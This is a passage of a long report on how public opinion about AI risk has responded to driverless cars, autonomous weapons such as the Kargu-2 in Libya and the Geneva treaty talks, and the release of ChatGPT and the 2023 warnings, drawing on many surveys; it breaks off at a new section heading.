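People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one than people who have not. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 40% of those who had ridden in one said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of everyone else (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, found a similar gap in a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March, where 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders said they would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone.

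Neither survey followed the same people before and after a ride, and anyone terrified of the cars would not have booked one. Batur and Pendyala also found that people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65, and younger people were already more comfortable with the cars. Evidence from a self-driving shuttle in Las Vegas is slightly better, because many passengers told AAA that the ride had improved their opinion. But passengers chose whether to answer, and riding a shuttle is a gentler test than crossing a city in traffic.

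Too few people have ridden in a driverless vehicle to affect the national figures much, even if the ride won all of them over. In Pew's survey, 7% of all adults were extremely or very comfortable with riding in one, only two points more than among people who had never done so. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo's cars are common, only 5% of 1,280 residents had recently used a driverless taxi, and most doubted that they were safe, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Nationally, 71% of Pew's respondents would be uncomfortable in a driverless vehicle. Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains*, with 73% uneasy.

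### Why a machine's crash seems worse

One reason a good safety record has not reassured people more may be that they judge a machine's crash more harshly than a person's. Liu, Du and Xu (2019), in *Machines versus Humans*, described the same accident to different people and changed only whether a human or a self-driving car had caused it. People considered the accident more serious when the self-driving car had caused it.

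People may blame a self-driving car even when somebody else is at fault. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reported three experiments with 5,148 participants on crashes in which another driver hit a self-driving car or otherwise caused the collision. The unusual car drew people's attention, and they imagined what it could have done differently. They then held its maker more liable than they would have held a human driver in the same position. The Cruise collision was partly similar. A human driver hit the woman first and fled, but nearly all the coverage was about the robotaxi, although Cruise was to blame for dragging her and for what it told officials.

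The bias is not universal. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked about cars that a human and a machine controlled together, as in the Tempe crash. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. Prosecutors did much the same after Herzberg's death, charging the backup driver and not Uber. This weakens the expectation that accidents will teach people about the dangers of AI, because the public can blame human carelessness as long as a human is supposed to be supervising.

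People also have a sensible reason to be stricter with a machine than with a human driver. A drunk driver's mistake affects one car, but thousands of cars may be running the same faulty software. The school bus violations in Austin kept happening because every Waymo in the city had the same flaw.

### Road safety or AI risk?

None of these polls shows that a crash, or years of successful service, changed anyone's view of advanced AI. The AAA Foundation asked drivers about malfunctions, hacking, privacy and price. In 2025, 81% were very or extremely concerned that a fully self-driving car would malfunction. They were worried about the car's competence, not about AI having the wrong goals, which was Bostrom's concern. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reported that Texans supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies, which people might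 also want from an airline.

Zhang and Dafoe's June 2018 survey comes closest to a direct comparison, since it covered both subjects and took place less than three months after Herzberg's death. On average, respondents put the chance that problems with autonomous vehicles would affect large numbers of Americans at 62%, and the chance for a critical failure of an AI system at 55%. They also rated the AI failure as the least important of 13 issues, though the scores were close together. Without an earlier survey, we can't tell whether the well-publicized crash had changed these answers, but it had not put catastrophic AI failures at the top of people's concerns.

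Pew's February 2026 survey covered both driverless cars and attitudes to AI, so a researcher could check whether people who had ridden in a driverless car were less worried about AI in general. Bishop compares riders and non-riders only on how comfortable they would be in the car. Batur and Pendyala come a little closer to answering the broader question. They found that riders were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transportation to be more reliable, but just as likely to want manual control of the car and to want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transportation. The experience seems to have made riders trust the vehicle more, but they still wanted as much oversight as others did.

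Events have matched Bostrom's scenario up to the point where the vehicles become safer, but public trust has not kept up with the safety statistics. After a decade of progress, most Americans were still afraid to ride in a driverless car. Trucks, the example Bostrom chose, worry people even more. In a 2026 online survey by J.D. Power, a market research company, only 16% of vehicle owners were comfortable sharing the road with fully automated semi-trucks.

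Bostrom's final step, in which people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI, has even less support, since Pew found that Americans expect AI to do more harm than good. His scenario could still come true, because it unfolds over many years and most people have never been in a driverless car. If riding in one creates trust, more people will trust them as the service expands. But they would also have to apply what they had learned about cars to other AI systems, and so far the public has treated driverless vehicles as a matter of road safety.

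## Autonomous weapons

People mostly formed their opinions of chatbots and driverless cars after companies began offering them. But campaigners called for a ban on autonomous weapons years before anyone reported that one had hunted people. If advance warning helps the public recognize a danger when it arrives, the campaigners' warnings should have helped.

### Where autonomy begins

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The weapon does this when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová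 on the ICRC's website, reproduces this definition along with arguments about what it covers.

Broadly defined, autonomous weapons are old. They include land mines, which explode when someone steps on them. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, is a "loitering munition" that can circle for up to nine hours searching for air-defense radars, and dives into any it detects. Its manufacturer calls it autonomous, but some experts reserve the term for more flexible machines.

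Air-defense systems such as the American Patriot are also highly automated, because incoming missiles leave operators little time to think. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistook two allied aircraft for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The campaign against "killer robots" did not begin until nine years later.

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are harder to classify. A pilot picks a target on a screen, and software steers the drone for the last few seconds in case jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person chose the target, the drone falls outside the ICRC's definition. But a similar camera and computer could search for a target without a pilot.

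### The campaign before the weapons

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. They argued that machines could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers or judge whether an attack justified the harm it would do to civilians. They also argued that machines would feel no compassion and that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for what the machines did. The following April a group of organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Such a ban had a precedent, since governments had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 before armies used them.

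The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also works on AI risk, published an open letter in July 2015 calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Thousands of AI researchers eventually signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The signatories' main concern was an arms race, in which one country would deploy the weapons, its rivals would feel they had to follow, and competition would make the weapons better and cheaper. Some would then reach the black market, where terrorists and dictators could buy them. The signatories also feared that such weapons would set off a public backlash against AI and deprive people of its benefits, so they were not hoping to make the public more afraid of AI in general.

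In November 2017 the institute and Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film that they showed to diplomats in Geneva. In the film, an executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognizes a person's face and fires a small explosive charge into their skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones to kill politicians and students.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepted that much of the technology existed but thought the story depended on several unlikely assumptions. Governments would have to mass-produce tiny drones for killing crowds, fail to develop defenses against them, and let terrorists obtain huge numbers of the drones. The terrorists would then have to be able to carry out a large coordinated attack. Scharre argued that nets and jamming can stop small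 drones, and that a treaty would not stop terrorists from building their own. Russell and his colleagues answered that people cannot live behind chicken wire, and that a treaty could prevent the mass production that would make such attacks possible.

The war in Ukraine has since provided some evidence for each side. Soldiers have hung nets over roads, as Scharre would have expected, while factories have produced millions of small attack drones. But the drones in the film do exactly what their users want, so viewers could fully accept its warning about people misusing AI without concluding that an AI might act against its developers' intentions.

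### Libya, Ukraine and Gaza

The first widely reported use of autonomous weapons was in Libya's civil war. In March 2020 forces allied with the Tripoli government began an offensive against General Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors that dives into its target. According to the panel, the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

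The passage takes up a few lines of a 548-page report. The panel did not say whether a Kargu-2 had attacked anyone while operating by itself, or whether one had killed anybody. It listed the same drone as a loitering munition in a table of arms shipments. The Verge took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's forces, but in the report it refers to anti-aircraft missile systems. Long-range rockets and howitzers were also firing in the offensive, so it would have been difficult to attribute any death to one weapon.

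Journalists noticed the passage in late May 2021, more than a year after the offensive. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) hedged its headline and warned that nobody had confirmed the story. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) noted that the panel had not said whether there were casualties, and GPB, a public broadcaster in the US state of Georgia, made a similar point. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* went further than the evidence. Some experts thought that even an autonomous attack would not have been news because the Harpy had existed for so long. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, disagreed because the Kargu-2 seems to use machine learning to recognize people. The Harpy homes in on radar, so a child would not attract it, but image-recognition software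 could mistake a child for a soldier.

In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had, on a small scale, found and attacked targets without a human operator. Three years later autonomous drones and ground robots were an important part of Ukraine's defense. Most of this change had come through small additions to drones that people already flew. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) still said weapons with minimal human oversight "may become common on battlefields".

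In Gaza the controversy was about software that recommends targets. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence. Even by the officers' account, people approved the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, though a 20-second review may not give them much control. Similar concerns followed American air strikes on Iran in 2026, which reportedly relied on AI to select targets.

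None of these cases became a focusing event in Birkland's sense, and the Libyan case shows several reasons why. Policymakers and the public did not learn of it when it happened, no victim was publicly named, and experts could not agree on whether it had happened at all. Better reporting might not have helped, because autonomy is a matter of programming. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. When a robotaxi drags a pedestrian, there is video, a company to question and a regulator that can suspend the company's permit. A drone, by contrast, destroys itself in a war zone, and the army that launched it has good reasons not to explain how it worked.

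War also affects how people respond to autonomous weapons. The deaths in Gaza drew far more attention than the software, and people who sympathize with Ukraine may welcome a drone that jamming cannot stop. An autonomous weapon that killed civilians in a peaceful city would better test whether such weapons can alarm the public.

### What people think of the weapons

Polls have found opposition to autonomous weapons from the start. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, about 55% of Americans opposed them. Another 26% supported them at least somewhat, most often because the weapons might protect American troops, according to Duck of Minerva's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013). Yet active-duty troops were the most opposed.

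The polling company Ipsos later asked people in many countries about the weapons on behalf of the campaign. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) and Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) give these averages:

| Ipsos survey | Countries | Opposed | Not opposed | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
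| Late 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 28 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

The 5-point rise after 2017 may reflect growing opposition, as campaigners said, but the set of countries changed between the surveys, and adding a few countries with strong views could move the average. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) explains that in 10 of the 28 countries, the people who answered online were richer and better connected than the general population. The last of these surveys ended four months before the headlines about Libya, so they can't show whether the news changed anyone's mind.

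Opposition was common even where governments resisted a ban. In the 2018 survey, 59% of Russians and 52% of Americans were opposed, according to Amnesty International. Opposition was highest in Turkey, at 78%, and a Turkish company made the drone that appeared in Libya less than two years later. Support was highest in India, at 50%, and Israel, at 41%.

Even more people support a ban when pollsters ask about it directly. For Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019), YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their government should work toward a ban. Only 13% said no, as Swissinfo reported, and support reached 81% in Ireland. YouGov's question did not mention any drawbacks of a ban, such as an enemy ignoring it.

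In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different information about autonomous weapons before asking their opinion. Support rose when he described the weapons as more effective than the alternatives or as a way to protect American troops. Opposition also weakened when people heard that other countries were developing them. In a talk covered in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that if adversaries already had the technology, "all of a sudden those morals qualms go away".

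The result mattered legally because of the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Campaigners had cited polls as evidence that autonomous weapons violate the clause. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say so, since public opinion depended so much on context.

Carpenter objected that Horowitz had asked people to consider short-term military need alone, much as a question about a ticking bomb makes torture look reasonable. In her view, conscience means what people think is right, which can differ from what they would accept in an emergency. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that the public hears about weapons from politicians and generals who make exactly these arguments about military need. He acknowledged that he had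 used a convenience sample and had not tested a version in which autonomous weapons performed worse than others. Carpenter may be right about what conscience means, but Horowitz's experiments are the better guide to what public opinion would be in a war.

*Algorithmic Aversion* reports a later experiment on the reasons for this opposition. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a UN-backed force deciding how to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. They chose between a drone with a human pilot and one whose computer would select the target. Of those given no further information, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. Other groups read either that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents or that the piloted drone was more likely to do so.

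The published results are odds ratios, which can be converted to approximate percentages. A share of 7% is odds of 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. Telling people that the risks were equal doubled the odds to about 0.15, or roughly 13%. Telling them that the piloted drone was slightly more error-prone raised the odds another tenfold, to about 1.5, or roughly 60%. A larger safety advantage made little further difference. Assuring people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

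In a separate sample, people guessed that an autonomous drone would misidentify its target 55% of the time and a piloted one 37%. Much of the opposition therefore seems to come from a belief that autonomous weapons make more mistakes, which better technology could change. Bostrom had this change in mind when he imagined military drones whose mistakes became rarer. But the scenario was hypothetical, and people may be slower to believe an army's safety figures than a researcher's. Some would also object however accurate the weapons became. In Ipsos's 2018 survey, 66% of opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill.

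*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most recent large survey, which covered a wider range of military uses. In January 2026, Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate six uses of AI were, from analyzing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous weapon came last in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The question described a defensive system on a battlefield, which is about the most acceptable form such a weapon could take. This may help explain why respondents seem much more tolerant than those in the Ipsos polls for the campaign.

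### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its member states set up a group of experts on the subject at the end of 2016. The treaty has 128 member states, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, moved faster. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later it passed another by 166 to 3. These resolutions expressed concern and arranged further consultations but did not restrict any weapons. The United States voted for both, then joined Russia in voting against a third in 2025. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had meanwhile called for a binding treaty by 2026.

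The convention's review conference in November 2026 was the last good chance to start negotiations by that date. On the opening day, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the campaign counted 130 countries in favor of a binding agreement and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The American delegation preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

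*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is a detailed account of the week from a treaty supporter's point of view. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening delegates had bracketed every important word of it as disputed. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both terms, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

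The experts will therefore draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the outcome. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, noted that governments had missed Guterres's deadline.

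More public concern probably would not have changed this result. Most people in most countries polled already opposed the weapons, a well-organized campaign had a solution ready, and most governments supported it. In Kingdon's terms, the obstacle was politics, since the countries with the most to lose from a treaty each had a veto. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere without them, as other governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which neither the United States nor Russia joined.

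### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, a contract dispute brought autonomous weapons into the news. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the AI company Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company agree by a deadline to allow all lawful uses of Claude.

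Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be important for defending the country but argued that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. Pentagon officials said they had no intention of using Claude in either way, but they objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could expose the military to sabotage or spying. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

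Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one of the designations was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On October 13 the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling was still in force in mid-November.

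Unlike the attack in Libya, the dispute had named opponents, a deadline and a public refusal. Ordinary people also responded, making Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. They may have downloaded it to support the company, because they disliked the president or out of curiosity, so the downloads are weak evidence of opinion on the weapons. Jungherr and colleagues finished their survey just before the confrontation, so repeating their questions could help show whether it changed people's views.

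The two rulings dealt with free speech and the government's power over its suppliers, and neither decided whether a machine should be allowed to choose whom to kill. So far the main policy consequence has been a penalty for the company that asked for limits.

### Did "killer robots" help people understand AI risk?

Supporters of the campaign can argue that it made an abstract concern concrete. Few people have an opinion about whether an AI's goals match its developers' intentions, but almost anyone can understand a machine that decides whom to kill. "Meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners and the ICRC use, also matters for AI risk. The campaign also gave AI researchers practice in warning the public together. Some people worked on both autonomous weapons and AI risk, including Russell and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who called the outcome in Geneva an "empty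 agreement".

Critics think the image of the killer robot did damage. In *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, Rahtz (2017) recalls that media hyperbole had kept him from taking the weapons seriously, since the stories never mentioned the danger of an arms race. He also thought that articles illustrated with the Terminator and celebrities' warnings about superintelligence had made research on AI risk look silly. Some AI developers became defensive, and he feared that talented people would avoid the field. These are one researcher's impressions. Despite his concerns, he wanted organizations to endorse the campaign.

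The image of armed robots can also mislead people about where the danger lies. An AI system would not need a robot body or a weapon to cause a catastrophe, and a treaty on weapons would not restrict the development of more capable AI. Someone who pictures AI risk this way could reasonably expect soldiers and diplomats to deal with it.

The polls suggest the campaign had less influence on public understanding than either side assumes. Carpenter found majority opposition within months of the campaign's launch, so most of that opposition probably predated it. Opponents in the Ipsos survey mostly gave moral reasons or worried about accountability, and in another poll 42% worried about malfunctions. People can hold all of these objections without having considered that an AI might pursue its own goals.

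Jungherr and colleagues asked people about several dangers of AI, including job losses, loss of control over their lives and threats to humanity's existence. Surprisingly, with other attitudes held equal, those who saw more danger were slightly more willing to accept military AI, even the fully autonomous weapon. They may have reasoned that such a powerful technology should not be left to their country's enemies, or they may simply have thought that AI matters a great deal. Some may have taken the 2015 letter's warning of an arms race as a reason for their own country to develop these weapons.

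## ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT free of charge on November 30, 2022, and it had more than a million users within days. Anyone with an internet connection could try it, whereas hardly anyone outside the armed forces has watched an autonomous weapon at work, and most people have never been in a driverless car. Like Deep Blue's victory, the release was a capability demonstration, but people did not need a journalist or a professor to tell them what the machine could do. They could ask it for a poem or computer code and show the result, including any mistakes, to their friends.

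Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) call the launch of ChatGPT a focusing event in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*. They use the term more loosely than Birkland does, for a staged occasion that gets many people talking about what a technology means. Under Birkland's definition, the launch would count only if it revealed possible future harm, and people disagreed about whether it had.

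### Six months of warnings

On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, published another open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signers' reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to losing control of civilization, so someone could support the pause without believing in AI risk. Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among the signers, but no major laboratory paused.

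On May 16 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee and proposed an agency to license the most powerful models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman replied by talking about jobs rather than human extinction.

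The third warning came on May 30, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two pioneers of neural networks, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently become much more worried. The statement proposed no policy, which made it easier for people who disagreed about remedies to sign.

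### In the newspapers and on Twitter

Newspapers wrote far more about AI after ChatGPT's release, and more negatively. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) compared headlines from before and after the release in ten European and American newspapers. The number of headlines about AI grew fivefold, positive sentiment fell by 26% and negative sentiment rose by 59%. The paper's index of "AI anxiety", which combines several features of the headlines, rose by 61% in regional newspapers but fell by 7% in national ones. The period after the release also included GPT-4 and the pause letter, so these figures cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings.

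The Twitter data are easier to interpret on this point because they end on February 1, 2023, before any of the three warnings. Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3.8 million posts about ChatGPT by 1.6 million users. About half the posts were neutral, 31% were positive and the rest were negative. Programmers and statisticians joined the conversation early, while people whose jobs depend on writing tended to join later and were less likely to be positive. One wave of anger among writers, editors and art directors followed a December 10 post by someone who had used ChatGPT and other AI tools to publish a children's book.

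The conversation became more critical over those two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute this mainly to skeptics joining in, not to early enthusiasts changing their minds. A reader who saw only the average tone would have concluded that ChatGPT was turning people against AI. Random-sample polls avoid this problem because their samples don't depend on who chooses to join a conversation.

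### Pew's question, 2021 to 2026

Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports all six results.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
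| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Concerned, ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Concerned, ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Concerned, ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Concerned, ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Almost all of the increase came between December 2022 and the survey of July 31 to August 6, 2023. The second survey had 11,201 respondents, so a 14-point rise is far too large to be due to chance.

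Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* shows that concern rose both among people who had heard a lot about AI and among those who had heard a little. The share who were mostly concerned went from 31% to 47% in the first group and from 39% to 58% in the second. Greater awareness of AI is a less likely explanation for the overall rise, because the share who had heard a lot grew by only 7 points, to 33%, and this group had been the less worried one in December.

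Since then the total has barely changed. The national figure was the same in June 2026 as in August 2023, although AI improved greatly in between. Franklin's formula gives a margin of about 1.9 points for the difference between the 2023 and 2026 surveys, before adjusting for weighting, so changes of a point or two mean very little.

Although the total stayed flat, concern among adults under 30 rose by 13 points after 2023, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell by 12, a little in each survey. Jobs may explain part of the rise, since the share of young adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs grew from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats, but by June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later 56% of Democrats and 49%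 of Republicans were mostly concerned, as Roser notes.

Pew's question is about daily life, so it is a poor measure of opinion on AI risk. Someone who fears for their job and someone who fears extinction would give the same answer.

### Monmouth's question, 2015 and 2023

Pollsters at Monmouth University in New Jersey telephoned random samples of Americans in April 2015 and again from January 26 to 30, 2023. They asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The Monmouth University Poll (2023) reports both sets of answers.

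| | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat worried about human existence | 44% | 55% |
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
| AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| Thinking machines would hurt quality of life | 54% | 56% |

Monmouth gives a margin of error of 5.7 points for the 2023 poll, which had 805 respondents. If weighting affected the 2015 poll equally, the margin for the difference between the two polls is about 7.6 points. The 11-point rise in worry about AI's threat to human existence is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and opinion on AI's everyday effects did not change over the same period. Opposition to armed drones that decide which buildings to attack also rose, from 54% to 63%.

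Monmouth took its question about good and harm from a 1987 survey, in which 39% of Americans expected more harm than good, nearly the same share as in 2015 and 2023. But the share expecting more good than harm fell from 20% in 1987 to 9% in 2023. Most of that shift was to the middle answer, and it happened long before ChatGPT.

### Separating the product from the warnings

The first of the 2023 warnings came almost four months after ChatGPT's release. Comparing polls from before the release with polls from the months between the two events might show how ChatGPT alone affected public opinion.

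Pew's December 2022 survey and Monmouth's January 2023 poll both came between ChatGPT's release and the pause letter. Pew found almost no change from 2021, so the release evidently did not alarm the public at once, though many people had yet to try the chatbot. The rise to 55% in Monmouth's poll cannot be due to the pause letter, the hearing or the extinction statement, which all came later. ChatGPT may have caused some of it, but the previous poll was almost eight years old, and AlphaGo's victories and years of warnings from Musk and Stephen Hawking came in between. In the January poll, 40% of respondents had not heard of products like ChatGPT. People who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, which is hard to explain if the news had caused the worry.

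Most of Pew's increase must have come after December, in the same months as GPT-4's release, the letters and the hearing. No random-sample poll seems to have repeated a question at short intervals during that spring. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list later extended through 2023, includes several opt-in polls that did.

| Question, and who asked it | First result | Later result |
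|---|---|---|
| AI that writes text is bad for society (YouGov) | 36%, January | 34%, May |
| Such AI is good for society (YouGov) | 13%, January | 19%, May |
| Support a federal agency for AI (Data for Progress) | 62%, March | 62%, September |
| Support a six-month pause on some AI (YouGov) | 58%, April | 58%, August |
| Worry at least "a fair amount" about AI (Rethink Priorities) | 29%, April | 32%, June |

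The last row is the best test of the extinction statement's effect. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked people in mid-April how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and asked again on June 2 and 3, days after the statement. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no difference. The respondents came from a paid opt-in panel, but the surveys should still have shown a large, sudden change if there had been one.

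The same survey suggests why the statement made so little difference. When people read it, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 15% or more, although the most common answer was around 1%. Yet 68% said they worried about AI only a little or not at all. Many Americans endorsed the warning when a pollster showed it to them but otherwise gave it little thought. In a Fox News poll that spring, AI ranked 13th of 16 issues by the number of people concerned about it.

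These polls are weaker evidence of the pause letter's effect. YouGov first asked about a six-month pause within days of the letter, in a poll of 20,810 adults. According to AI Impacts, 69% were in favor, but respondents had just read a message supporting a pause. A follow-up survey about a week later, with some questions changed, found 58% in favor. Without a poll from before the letter, neither figure shows whether it changed anyone's mind. In the larger poll, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The combined 46% is lower than Monmouth's 55% in January, but the two polls differed in wording and method.

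The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more attention to AI risk, surveys about 300 Americans at a time, asking them to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. This open question avoids suggesting AI to respondents. AI appeared in 7% of the lists in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023, according to the group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. That 5-point rise would only just exceed the margin of error even if the samples were random, and they came from the same kind of paid panel. The share then rose to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026, while Pew's total stayed flat. The question comes closer than Pew's to measuring how readily people think of AI as a threat. The group does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself, because some respondents don't answer seriously.

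*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from outside the United States that also spans the whole period. It surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and another 1,500 in July and August 2023 on how acceptable it would be to use AI for seven kinds of decision, including hiring, medical diagnosis and releasing prisoners. On average across the seven, the share answering "not at all acceptable" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%. By the second survey, 96% had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. Baumann and colleagues suspect that news about chatbots inventing facts or showing bias contributed to the change. The results show growing wariness of AI in ordinary institutions, which has little to do with fear of extinction.

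More polls would have helped, but timing could never completely separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings. The pause letter was a response to GPT-4, and its signatories named that model as the limit. ChatGPT also gave experts an audience. When Bill Joy published his warning in 2000, readers had nothing comparable to try and mostly ignored it. ChatGPT probably made people willing to listen, and the warnings gave them something to worry about, but the polls cannot prove this. They do show that the most explicit warning, the statement on extinction, caused no immediate jump in everyday worry.

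### What governments did in 2023

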